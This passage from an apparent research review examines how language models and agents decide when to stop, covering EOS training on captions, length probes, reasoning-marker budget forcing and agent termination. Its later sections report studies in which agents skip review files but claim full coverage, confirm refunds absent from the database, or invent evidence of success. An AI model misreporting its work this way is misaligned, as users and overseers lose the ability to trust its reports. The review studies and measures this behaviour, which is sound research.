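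The peak is weaker evidence that the model tracks whether the report is complete than it may look, because a model that raised its stop probability after every full stop would also produce one. The last position of a report comes right after a full stop, while nearly all the positions around it are mid-sentence. A better test would compare the last position with the ends of earlier sentences in the same report.

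The study's other model, QoQ-Med, wrote reports averaging 127.9 tokens under a cap of 128, so almost none of them ended on their own. Putting 32 complete sample reports in the prompt left the average at 127.9. After training with the weighted end marker, the average fell to 84.8.

### Weakening and strengthening the stop

Image captions are useful for studying stops because when a model writes for longer, a researcher can check whether the extra text is true. In *The Devil is in the EOS*, Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025) started with three models whose developers had fine-tuned them on COCO, a dataset of photographs with short captions. These models wrote about ten words per picture. In each step of the new training, a model wrote a caption, and the training lowered the probability of the EOS that ended it. The training did not reward any particular text in place of the EOS.

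Captions grew to between 23 and 39 words on a benchmark of detailed descriptions, and much of the added text was correct. Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024), in *Less is More*, had made the opposite change to models that write long captions. They left EOS out of the probability calculation wherever the training caption continued, so training no longer pushed the stop probability down at those positions but still pushed it up where captions ended. The table shows what each change did on COCO photographs. The last column is the share of mentioned objects that the reference annotations don't contain.

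| Model | Stop probability | Reference objects mentioned | Mentioned objects not in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 OPT | weakened | 48.6% → 60.8% | 2.5% → 6.2% |
| BLIP-2 T5 | weakened | 43.8% → 60.8% | 2.4% → 7.3% |
| PaliGemma | weakened | 54.9% → 57.9% | 3.8% → 4.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | strengthened | 77.1% → 75.7% | 15.4% → 12.3% |
| LLaVA 7B | strengthened | 64.8% → 57.1% | 13.8% → 13.2% |
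| MiniGPT-v2 | strengthened | 66.3% → 66.6% | 11.1% → 9.8% |

The first three models had plenty left to describe when they stopped at ten words, so the length of COCO captions must have determined where they stopped, not the content of the picture. Their error figures are probably too high, because a short reference caption leaves out many objects that are in the picture. LLaVA-1.5, by contrast, was trained on captions with more detail than it could recognize, and it kept writing after it had run out of things it could describe reliably. Yue and colleagues' change shortened its captions by about a fifth and removed a larger share of its errors than of its correct objects. The original LLaVA lost a good deal of correct detail for a small gain.

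Yue and colleagues' method only works with limited training, and they trained for a single pass through the data. Without the terms that push h down, the part of the loss that depends on h is −q log h, which is smallest at h = 1 however rare ends are. A model trained this way for long enough would stop at the first plausible place.

Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva also tried forbidding EOS during generation, without any training. Captions became longer but much less coherent. On the same benchmark of detailed descriptions, GPT-4 rated PaliGemma's captions 3.42 out of 5 for coherence before any change, 2.02 with EOS forbidden and 3.41 after the training. With EOS forbidden, the output was usually several short captions in a row. In one example, PaliGemma still completed its description of two children hugging in about ten words, then described them again, and then a third time in capital letters.

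After the training, the new details appeared inside the captions, such as a house with lights behind the Christmas tree, rather than in an extra caption at the end. In BLIP-2 T5, the stop probability dropped at first, then rose substantially, and dropped again around the time the captions suddenly got longer. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva suggest that the penalty discourages whole families of sentences that tend to end early. If so, the kind of sentence a model starts writing affects whether it stops at ten words, well before it reaches the full stop.

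BLIP-2 OPT, one of the three models, used a line break as its stop token for captions, although its language model had a separate EOS token from pretraining. This mismatch probably contributed to the drop in its coherence from 3.10 to 2.41 after the training.

### Changing the picture under a fixed caption

Yue and colleagues tried to test whether the stop probability depends on comparing the text with the task, which none of the work above does. They studied LLaVA-1.5 7B with 500 detailed captions, and first estimated which parts of the input affect the prediction of EOS, using attention weights and the sensitivity of the loss to them. When the model predicted an ordinary word near the end of a caption, the current sentence mattered about as much as all the earlier ones together, but the earlier sentences mattered far more when it predicted EOS.

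They took this as a sign that the model checks the whole caption before it stops. The comparison isn't quite fair, because EOS comes after a full stop and most of the ordinary words came from the middle of a sentence. The first word of a new sentence would have been a better comparison, because it also depends heavily on what earlier sentences have covered.

In their next, stronger experiment, they kept the caption fixed and recorded the stop probability after each sentence while testing three changes to the model's input. The stop probability rose when they covered the picture with noise, which left less to see. It fell when they placed a second, random picture beside the first, and when they prevented the model from attending to the first 30 tokens of the caption, which hid part of what it had already described. The number of tokens stayed the same in all three tests, so text length alone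 can't explain the changes.

This is the best evidence in these studies that a tuned model's stop probability depends on how much of the task remains. However, the effects of the two changes to the picture could have a simpler explanation. Blurry pictures may have short captions in the training data, and busy pictures may have long ones. A model could then estimate a length from the picture and count toward it, without checking which objects the text has mentioned. The effect of hiding tokens is harder to explain this way, though a model that counts by attending to earlier tokens would reach a lower count if 30 of them were hidden.

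Replacing the picture with an unrelated one separates these explanations better. The new picture has about as much to describe on average, but the caption no longer matches it. The stop probability should stay about the same if the model only counts, and fall if it compares the text with the picture. Yue and colleagues built this variant as a supplementary check and based their main argument on the other three tests.

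### Predicting the length of a reply from the prompt

A model that counts toward an estimated length must have the estimate somewhere in its hidden states. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for this estimate before the model had written anything. They ran prompts from UltraChat, a collection of general chat requests, through four tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base versions. For each prompt, they saved the hidden states that produce the first token of the reply, then generated the reply with greedy decoding and counted its tokens. They trained a probe with one small hidden layer on 60% of the data to predict the count from the saved states. They used another 20% to choose the best layer and probe size, and tested the probe on the rest. They left out replies longer than 1,000 tokens.

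In the tuned models, predicted and actual lengths correlated strongly. The correlation was weaker but still positive in the base models, which were given sample questions and answers first. Fine-tuning therefore seems to make reply length easier to predict from the prompt, as expected if it teaches a model standard lengths for different kinds of request. Information about reply length was weak in the early layers, strongest in the middle ones, and somewhat weaker in the late ones.

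The probe's predictions were less accurate on prompts from a different collection, but the correlation was still strong. In a separate comparison of four model families, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models gave better predictions than smaller ones in the same family, but not necessarily better than smaller ones in other families.

For comparison, Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers in tokens. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and most of the tuned models did only slightly better. The probe did far better than both. This baseline is easy to beat, though, because a model may encode a good estimate of its answer's length without having been trained to express it as a number of tokens.

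Dong and colleagues ran a similar test on mathematics problems, using the probe to predict how many numbered steps the solution would take. Again, the probe worked in both kinds of model and worked better in the tuned ones.

### A plan at the start and a count at the end

In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) used probes to separate a plan for the length of a reply from a running count of its length so far. LARFT trains models to write a requested number of words by rewarding outputs close to that length and training the model to count the words in its own outputs.

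The researchers compared three versions of Qwen2.5-7B: the original, one trained only with the length reward, and one trained with LARFT. Each version wrote 100 replies to requests for between 128 and 512 words. A linear probe then predicted each reply's actual length from the hidden state at one token. At the first token, the probe could only use information from the prompt or from a plan for the reply, while the hidden state at the last token could also contain a running count of the length.

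The first-token probe found almost no information about length in the early layers, but its correlation rose sharply around layer 10 of 28. The last-token probe's correlation was already high at layer 2. The LARFT model had the highest correlation at the first token and the highest overall at the last. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their training improved both how the model plans length and how it tracks length as it writes.

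The result at the first token has a simpler explanation. Every prompt contained the requested length, so a probe could predict the actual length from the request alone. Zhang and colleagues used the actual length as the target to avoid this, but the actual and requested lengths are nearly the same for a model that follows length instructions well. On the full benchmark, the original model missed the requested length by 31% on average and the LARFT model by 11%. If requests were spread evenly between 128 and 512 words and errors in both directions were equally common, a probe that used only the request would have a correlation with the actual length of about 0.65 for the original model and 0.92 for the LARFT model, even if the two models' hidden states at the first token were identical. A probe trained to predict how far the reply will miss the requested length would avoid this problem.

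The count at the last token is more straightforward but less surprising. A transformer needs position information to read text in order, and the number of tokens so far is closely related to position. The count would be the same whether the reply was complete or broke off in the middle of an argument.

### What else a length probe could read

Requests for essays get longer replies than factual questions. Suppose that half the prompts ask for essays, with replies averaging 400 tokens (standard deviation 100), and the other half ask factual questions, with replies averaging 50 tokens (standard deviation 30). A probe that detects only the type of request and always predicts that type's average would reach a correlation of 0.92 without any information about how a particular reply differs from that average.

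A strong correlation across general chat prompts doesn't show that the model has planned its answer. Testing the probe on a second collection of prompts rules out quirks of the first, but both collections mix requests that call for long answers with requests that call for short ones, so the probe may only be detecting the type of request. The rise in the middle layers doesn't show planning either, because recognizing an essay request may also take several layers.

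The most useful control would be a second predictor given only the words of the prompt. If it did as well as the probe, the hidden states would contain no more information about length than the prompt does. Dong and colleagues describe no such baseline for length. Their test with mathematics problems partly makes up for this, because all the prompts require the same kind of output. The probe must have used something that differs between problems, though that could be as simple as the number of quantities in the question.

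Greedy decoding also overstates how much the prompt determines reply length, because it produces only one reply per prompt. When the Wuhan group sampled replies instead, the longest replies to a typical prompt were many times the median length. A probe on the prompt cannot distinguish these replies, since they all share the same prompt. Dong and colleagues suggest training probes on the average of several sampled lengths, or on the whole distribution.

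Unlike a probe for length, a probe for completion has to compare equally long responses to the same request, one that has finished the task and one that hasn't. Otherwise, the probe can predict completion from position alone.

### Changing the hidden state

The main question that Dong and colleagues leave open is whether the information they found influences what the model writes.

*LARFT* has some evidence that a model can have information about length without using it. Zhang and colleagues trained four models only to count the words in a text, which hardly changed how well they followed length requests. Llama-3.2-3B's score went from 40.9 to 40.7, and Qwen2.5-3B's from 46.0 to 46.8. When the researchers then added the length reward, the models that had learned to count scored an average of 3.9 points higher than models trained with the reward alone. Learning to count apparently helped only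 once the reward trained the models to use it.

*Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the values of individual units in the output of the second layer's attention followed the number of tokens written so far. (Zhang and colleagues' probe also found the count at layer 2.) These units became more active when the prompt asked for a particular length. When the researchers multiplied the units' values by a constant during generation, the length of the output changed, but the text remained as informative as before.

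This is stronger evidence than that for the word counter in early translation models, which showed only that the counter and EOS were correlated. In a large model, altering the count alters the length of the output. But the experiment did not measure the stop probability on a fixed text. A model whose count is too high might also write terser sentences, which would shorten its reply even if the count had no direct effect on EOS. Like the translation counter, these units also do not track content, so they help explain how a model can stop at a typical or requested length, but not how it could recognize that an answer is complete.

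The hidden-state and caption experiments therefore support different accounts. Scaling the units changed a count and shortened or lengthened the output, as stopping by convention predicts. Adding a picture lowered the stop probability without changing the text, which fits stopping by task judgment, unless the model was only aiming at a longer caption. A tuned model may well do both, using the count to set a rough range of lengths and comparing the text with the task to choose a sentence end within that range.

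### How well calibrated chat models are

None of these studies checked how often a high-probability EOS was right in general chat replies, as Kumar and Sarawagi did for translations. Yoshida and colleagues measured stop probabilities in two general chat models, but only at the first position, where calibration is easy because hardly any request calls for an empty reply. Dong and colleagues used general chat requests but predicted lengths and didn't measure stop probabilities. Wu and colleagues looked at the stop probability near real ends, but in models for X-ray reports.

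That count is also harder to interpret for chat. A source sentence largely determines the length of its translation, but a good reply to a request for advice can be two sentences or ten. If the reference reply has ten sentences and the model assigns a high probability to stopping after two, this counts as an overconfident stop, even though the user might have preferred the shorter reply. A fair test would need several reference replies to each request, or people to judge after each sentence whether the reply could stop there.

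## Stopping when a problem or task is finished

A mathematics problem, unlike a request for advice, has one correct answer, and an airline's database shows whether a model has cancelled a flight as requested. For such tasks, researchers can check whether the model stopped before it had finished, or long afterwards.

### The end-of-thinking marker

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. The working ends with an end-of-thinking marker, often a closing "think" tag, and the answer ends with the usual end-of-turn token. The marker isn't a stop token, so the model goes on to generate its answer. But where the marker appears largely determines how much work the model does on the problem, because the answer is usually a short write-up of the result of the working. The formula for output length also applies to the working, with the marker's probability in place of h_t.

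Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a model of this type cheaply. They collected 1,000 difficult questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini reasoning models, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. A grading model marked only 53.6% of the answers correct. The researchers kept the wrong ones to capture the reasoning process, so nearly half of the end-of-thinking markers in the training data came after a wrong answer. Gemini may have stopped at those points because it judged the problem solved, but the fine-tuning could only teach the new model to stop where Gemini stops, not to stop once the answer is right.

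### Blocking the marker

Muennighoff and colleagues then controlled the length of the thinking with a method called budget forcing. The software inserts the end-of-thinking marker to cut the thinking short. To prolong it, the software blocks the marker when the model is about to produce it and adds "Wait" instead. In their example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets two and tries to finish. After "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

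The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the software blocked the marker twice and added different words. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

| Text added | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker not blocked | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Nothing | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
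| "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

Blocking the marker more often raised the AIME score to 56.7%, which is two more problems than the model solved without blocking. The gains levelled off by the sixth block, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

The model usually seems to stop after it has settled on an answer. Extra thinking didn't help on MATH500, and when the marker was blocked without adding a word, the model solved 14 fewer of the 500 problems. If it had been stopping at a customary length with its problems half done, extra thinking should have helped a great deal. The model may be judging that the problem is solved, or it may have learned a pattern in which the marker follows a stated answer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, since both would leave little for extra thinking to change.

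Later researchers found the gains unreliable. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that adding "Wait" sometimes improved accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Models repeated their previous answer to most problems and switched back and forth between answers on some others. The switching suggests that "Wait" acts partly as a cue that something is wrong, because people write it in ordinary text when they notice a mistake. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaced the marker with a new token trained to make further thinking useful. The new token beat "Wait" where "Wait" already helped, but gave no significant benefit elsewhere.

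Training can also remove the benefit of extra thinking. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes a Qwen3.5-4B model after reward training with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. When the researchers deleted the marker and the final answer, added "Wait" and let the model continue, it used more tokens, but its accuracy no longer rose with length. Training with the limit had evidently changed more than where the model placed the marker. This result shows what the model can do with extra thinking, and it favours neither explanation of why the model stops.

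### Thinking after the answer has appeared

A model that stops as soon as it has solved a problem should write little after the first correct answer. To measure how much models write after that point, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, split each solution to a MATH-500 problem into steps and divided the number of the step where the correct answer first appeared by the total number of steps. A 20-step solution that first reaches the answer at step 12 scores 0.6.

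In one example, a model reached the correct answer within 500 tokens and continued for another 452. All three models tested kept generating steps after reaching the answer in more than half of the samples. The largest, Qwen3-8B, did not do much better than a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters.

The extra steps that Huang and colleagues call redundant can be recognized as redundant only in hindsight. Suppose a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, and checking it corrects half of the mistakes. Checking then raises accuracy to 90%, but this measure would classify the check as redundant in 80 of every 90 correct solutions, because the first answer was already right. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a similar boundary, the first point at which a program can verify a correct answer, without assuming that everything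 after it is redundant.

The measurement shows that writing the right answer isn't enough to make these models stop. They could continue because of a habit of checking, learned from training examples or from reward, or because of a sensible judgment made while still uncertain.

### Searching for a shorter solution

Huang and colleagues go further and conclude that reasoning models implicitly know when to stop, but that ordinary sampling hides this. Their evidence comes from a search that keeps several partial solutions at once and ranks them by average log-probability,

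Φ = (log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_k) / k,

where p_i is the probability that the model gave to token i and k is the number of tokens so far. Taking the average removes the penalty on every extra word that beam search had in translation.

In the main test, the search kept four partial solutions. At each step it extended each one with its eight most probable next tokens, making 32 candidates, and kept the four with the highest average. It ended as soon as one of them produced the end-of-thinking marker. The researchers compared this with a search that ranked candidates only by their newest token. They also varied how highly the marker had to rank among a solution's eight possible next tokens before the search accepted it.

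The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 MATH-500 problems, with a limit of 10,000 tokens.

| Method | Marker must rank in the | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | – | 0.84 | 3,419 |
| Search by newest token | top 8 | 0.79 | 2,129 |
| Search by newest token | top 6 | 0.82 | 2,333 |
| Search by newest token | top 4 | 0.89 | 2,609 |
| Search by average | top 8 | 0.92 | 2,609 |
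| Search by average | top 4 | 0.91 | 2,632 |

The search by average solved eight more problems than random sampling and used about a quarter fewer tokens. When a solution in this search reached the marker, the marker ranked first among the candidates. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is confident about ending a good line of reasoning.

The search may have found easier routes to the answer. It affects every token of the working, so it can save text by avoiding an early mistake as well as by ending sooner after the answer. It also returns the first solution to finish, which favours short ones. Muennighoff and colleagues had already found that when they sampled from their model until the thinking fell below a set length, tighter limits gave higher accuracy. (The tightest limit, 3,500 tokens, took an average of 655 attempts per problem.) They inspected one problem and found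 that the short solution went directly to the right method, while the longer one backtracked repeatedly. Selecting short solutions could therefore raise accuracy even if the model had not learned when to stop.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. In the paper's main results, the same 7-billion-parameter model scored 91.6% on the full set of 500 problems without any search. The 0.84 comes from a smaller set of problems with a limit of 10,000 tokens, and the random sampling did not exclude improbable tokens. A weak baseline may therefore account for some of the eight extra problems.

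The search by newest token gives better evidence. Accepting the marker only when it ranked in the top four, instead of anywhere in the top eight, raised accuracy from 0.79 to 0.89. Stopping worked better where the marker ranked higher, so its probability carries some information about whether the working is ready to end. *ThinkBrake* (2025) proposes using this information directly, by ending the thinking when the marker's log-probability comes close to that of the most probable token. But the information could be shallow, because a model that had only learned that the marker comes after a boxed answer or a concluding sentence would also rank it higher there.

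Huang and colleagues then used a version of the search in reward training, where it supplied two of the eight solutions to each question. Qwen3-8B's solutions to MATH-500 problems shrank from 5,640 tokens to 3,015, while accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.0%. Ordinary GRPO reduced them only to 4,470 tokens. The trained models also more often stopped thinking as soon as they had the correct answer. Much of the checking was evidently an unnecessary habit on these problems. This supports the view that the original stopping point was a convention, though the trained model may have replaced one habit with a shorter one.

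None of these experiments held the solution steps fixed, so they don't show whether the marker would be less likely after an equally long solution that reached a wrong answer.

### Hidden states and correct answers

A model can stop because its answer is right only if its hidden states contain some information about whether the answer is right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for this information with probes. They split the reasoning of six open reasoning models into passages wherever phrases such as "wait" or "double-check" marked a new attempt. Another model extracted each passage's answer and judged whether it was correct. They then used the probes to predict correctness from the hidden state at each passage's last token.

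The researchers measured success by the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figure was 0.84 on the MATH dataset and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The probes' scores were also fairly well calibrated on the kind of problem they were trained on, but this didn't always carry over to other kinds. A probe trained on MATH reached 0.76 on harder competition problems, but its probabilities were off by 28 percentage points on average.

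Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model was using this information by stopping its reasoning at the first answer that the probe scored above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy stayed at 88.6% and the model used 19% fewer tokens. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 reduced token use by 24%, with accuracy at 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of attempts was less accurate, at about 82.5% compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same token use.

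The model often kept working after its hidden states contained good evidence that its answer was right. If that evidence alone determined when the model produced the marker, the probe would have saved almost nothing. This result counts against the strongest version of task judgment, in which the model stops as soon as it has that evidence. A weaker version, in which the evidence only influences the marker's probability, is still possible because the researchers didn't measure that probability.

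It is also unclear whether the probe detects correct answers or easy questions. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) could predict from hidden states, after only a few tokens of working, whether the model would eventually be right. A prediction made that early probably depends on how difficult the question looks. A probe that gave easy questions high scores could also save tokens by stopping early on them, without checking whether the answers were correct. The comparison with a fixed number of attempts doesn't rule this out.

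*ROM* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing tokens from the same solution. The researchers took 61 of Qwen3-8B's solutions and trained a probe to distinguish the last 20 tokens of the first correct attempt from the 20 that followed. A classifier given only the tokens' positions did no better than chance, and one given only single words and word pairs was right 63.4% of the time. The hidden-state probe was right 84.6% of the time, even after the researchers removed what those words could predict. The hidden states therefore contain information about the change from a completed solution to further checking. But each of these attempts ended in a correct answer, so the probe could be detecting either the end of the solution or the correctness of the answer. *TERMINATOR* (2026) reports that the wording also changes, with models using words such as "hmm", "okay" and "another" at different rates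 before and after the final answer first appears.

*The Halt Vector* (2026) comes closest to showing what affects the length of thinking. Working with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the researchers found the point in each solution where the answer "locks on" and built a direction from the difference between average hidden states. The more strongly they added this direction to the model's hidden states, the shorter its outputs tended to be (correlation −0.82). As a control, they tested a direction built from a guessing game, which earlier research had linked to confidence and self-correction. This direction had almost nothing in common with the first and did not control when the model stopped thinking about mathematics.

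Something connected with a settled answer can therefore end the thinking, which is evidence for task judgment. However, a settled answer may still be wrong, and the control suggests that a general sense of confidence doesn't end the thinking. Pushing hidden states along a direction also doesn't show how strongly the model relies on that direction without intervention. It probably relies on it only weakly, given how much text the probes in the other experiments could save.

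### When an agent hands back the turn

An agent works through a task by calling tools, such as a command line or a customer database, until it writes a message that contains no tool call. The software treats that message as the final reply and hands the turn back to the user. (Some systems instead require an explicit call, such as "done" or "submit".)

An end token closes a tool call as well as a final reply, so a high probability of that token doesn't mean the agent is about to finish the task. The important choice comes earlier, when the model begins a summary for the user instead of another tool call. After that, it completes and ends the message much as it would in an ordinary chat.

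*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines two stopping errors. Termination is premature if the agent stops before its output meets the task's requirements. A "termination miss" happens when the agent keeps reasoning or calling tools after producing its final answer. The first definition also covers an agent that worked through every step but made a mistake, so failure rates alone are a poor measure of early stopping.

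### Reviews that stop before the last file

A better measure is whether the agent did all the steps it was asked to do. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five review tasks, such as checking a billing service for security problems or vetting a set of mathematical proofs. The files fit within every model's context window, so running out of room couldn't explain why an agent skipped a file. A file counted as covered if at least one line unique to it appeared in the agent's context.

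Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The table groups the runs by what the agent wrote about its coverage, for five of the models and for all twelve together.

| Model | Covered every file | Incomplete, gap disclosed | Incomplete, gap not mentioned | Incomplete, full review claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
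| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

In 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the skipped files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed deliberately planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered everything.

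The 152 reviews that disclosed a gap, about a fifth of the incomplete ones, are the most informative about stopping. In these runs the model reported that files remained and ended its turn anyway. It can't have stopped because it judged that it had done everything it was asked, although it may have judged that the rest didn't matter. In the runs with a false claim, the agent's context also included a record of which files it had opened, but its final message didn't match that record. The agents seem to stop when they have enough material for a report that looks finished, which favours convention as the explanation. Training that rewards reports for looking complete would encourage agents to stop at that point.

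Companies have started to measure this themselves. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards for its Claude 5 models, the safety reports that accompany a release. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work.

Early stopping also shows up in the length of coding runs. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compares 19 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. When different agents tried the same problem, the ones that succeeded took more steps than the ones that failed. Failed runs were longer overall, but difficult problems make every run longer and also cause more failures, so this is weak evidence that agents know when they haven't finished and keep trying. Each agent also applied much the same strategy regardless of what the problem required.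 This favours the view that agents stop by convention, although their habits could come from the software around the model as much as from the model's training.

### False reports of success

In customer service, a program can check the agent's closing message against the database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated conversations by agents from eight model families. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. They reported success in 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks, for example by confirming a refund that wasn't in the database. False reports made up about 6% of all the conversations.

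In telecom support, where the simulated customer could also act on the system and check whether the problem was fixed, only 3% of failures ended with a false report. If a customer writes that the phone still has no signal, the agent has evidence that the task isn't finished. The low rate suggests that a model considers the state of the task when the conversation makes it obvious, which favours task judgment as an explanation. Advani cautions that more settings of this kind would be needed to show that the customer's role caused the difference.

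He also studied older models on AppWorld, a set of tasks with simulated personal apps, where agents record "success" or "fail" when they finish. Agents of two designs recorded success every time they finished, whatever the outcome. This is a very clear case of convention, but it probably reflects how people built those agents. With the other two designs, agents that gave a status after failing recorded success 75.8% of the time. False reports were more common on easier tasks, where agents often looked up some information, changed nothing and reported success.

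An agent that falsely reports finishing a task may have stopped by habit, or it may have wrongly judged the task complete. The same uncertainty limits what one can conclude from an analysis by Mehta, described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), of 1,750 coding runs by four models. One model submitted work in every run, but an independent check accepted only 44% of its submissions. The model clearly submitted work whether or not it had succeeded. It may have misjudged its success or had no other way to finish, and the result favours neither explanation.

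*Failure as a Process* (2026) examines command-line coding agents in more detail. Most failed runs continued long after success had become impossible, so the agents were bad at recognizing when to give up as well as when they had finished. In 26% of failed runs, the agent invented evidence of success, starting at the point where it could no longer recover. This timing suggests that the model's output responds to the state of the task, but the output imitates the ending of a successful run. The result therefore provides some evidence for both explanations.

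The strongest evidence that models can judge whether a task is finished comes from experiments with robots. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested agents that control a robot by writing code and have to decide from camera images and sensor readings whether they have completed a task such as moving an object. They end an attempt by calling "done" and stating whether they succeeded. Three configurations were tested with 75 attempts each. In the best one, the agents claimed success in 54 of 55 successful attempts and in 3 of 20 failed ones. In the second, they claimed success in 97% of successful attempts and 34% of failed ones, and in the third, in 88% and 27%.

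If the agents had reported success regardless of the outcome, the rates would have been similar in both groups. They could therefore judge, though imperfectly, whether they had finished. But their instructions were to call "done" either when the task was complete or when they couldn't proceed, so their accurate claims don't show that this judgment alone determined when they stopped.

### Moving the stopping point with instructions

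Developers commonly tell coding agents to keep working until they have solved the problem. This suggests that agents sometimes stop too early by default and that developers expect the instruction to keep them working longer. The practice doesn't show how well the instruction works.

Smyth and colleagues also ran six of their models another 1,200 times on the same files and tasks, with half of the prompts requiring the agent to delegate substantial parts of the review to other agents and half prohibiting it. Agents covered more files when they had to delegate, so their default stopping point wasn't the limit of what they could do. Most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading, so the final message wasn't a reliable guide to what was left.

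Instructions also affect the length of thinking, though less precisely than blocking the marker does. Muennighoff and colleagues found that telling their model to think for a long time made it think longer and score higher than telling it to think briefly. But its best AIME score with either instruction was 36.7%, compared with 50% with no instruction about length. When they asked for a particular number of steps, the model changed the length of each step and used about the same number of tokens in total. Something other than the request determined that total, perhaps an estimate of the work the problem needed or the usual length of the working in its training data.

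Some models keep thinking even when the user tells them not to. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that whether a model answers directly depends on how far the format narrows the possible answers and whether the problem needs calculation, not on model size alone. If a model skips the working on an easy question but writes it out on a hard one under the same instruction, it is responding to something about the task. This is slight evidence that the model judges whether the task needs more work. But in most training data, questions that need calculation also come with written working, and a model that had learned only this pattern would behave the same way.
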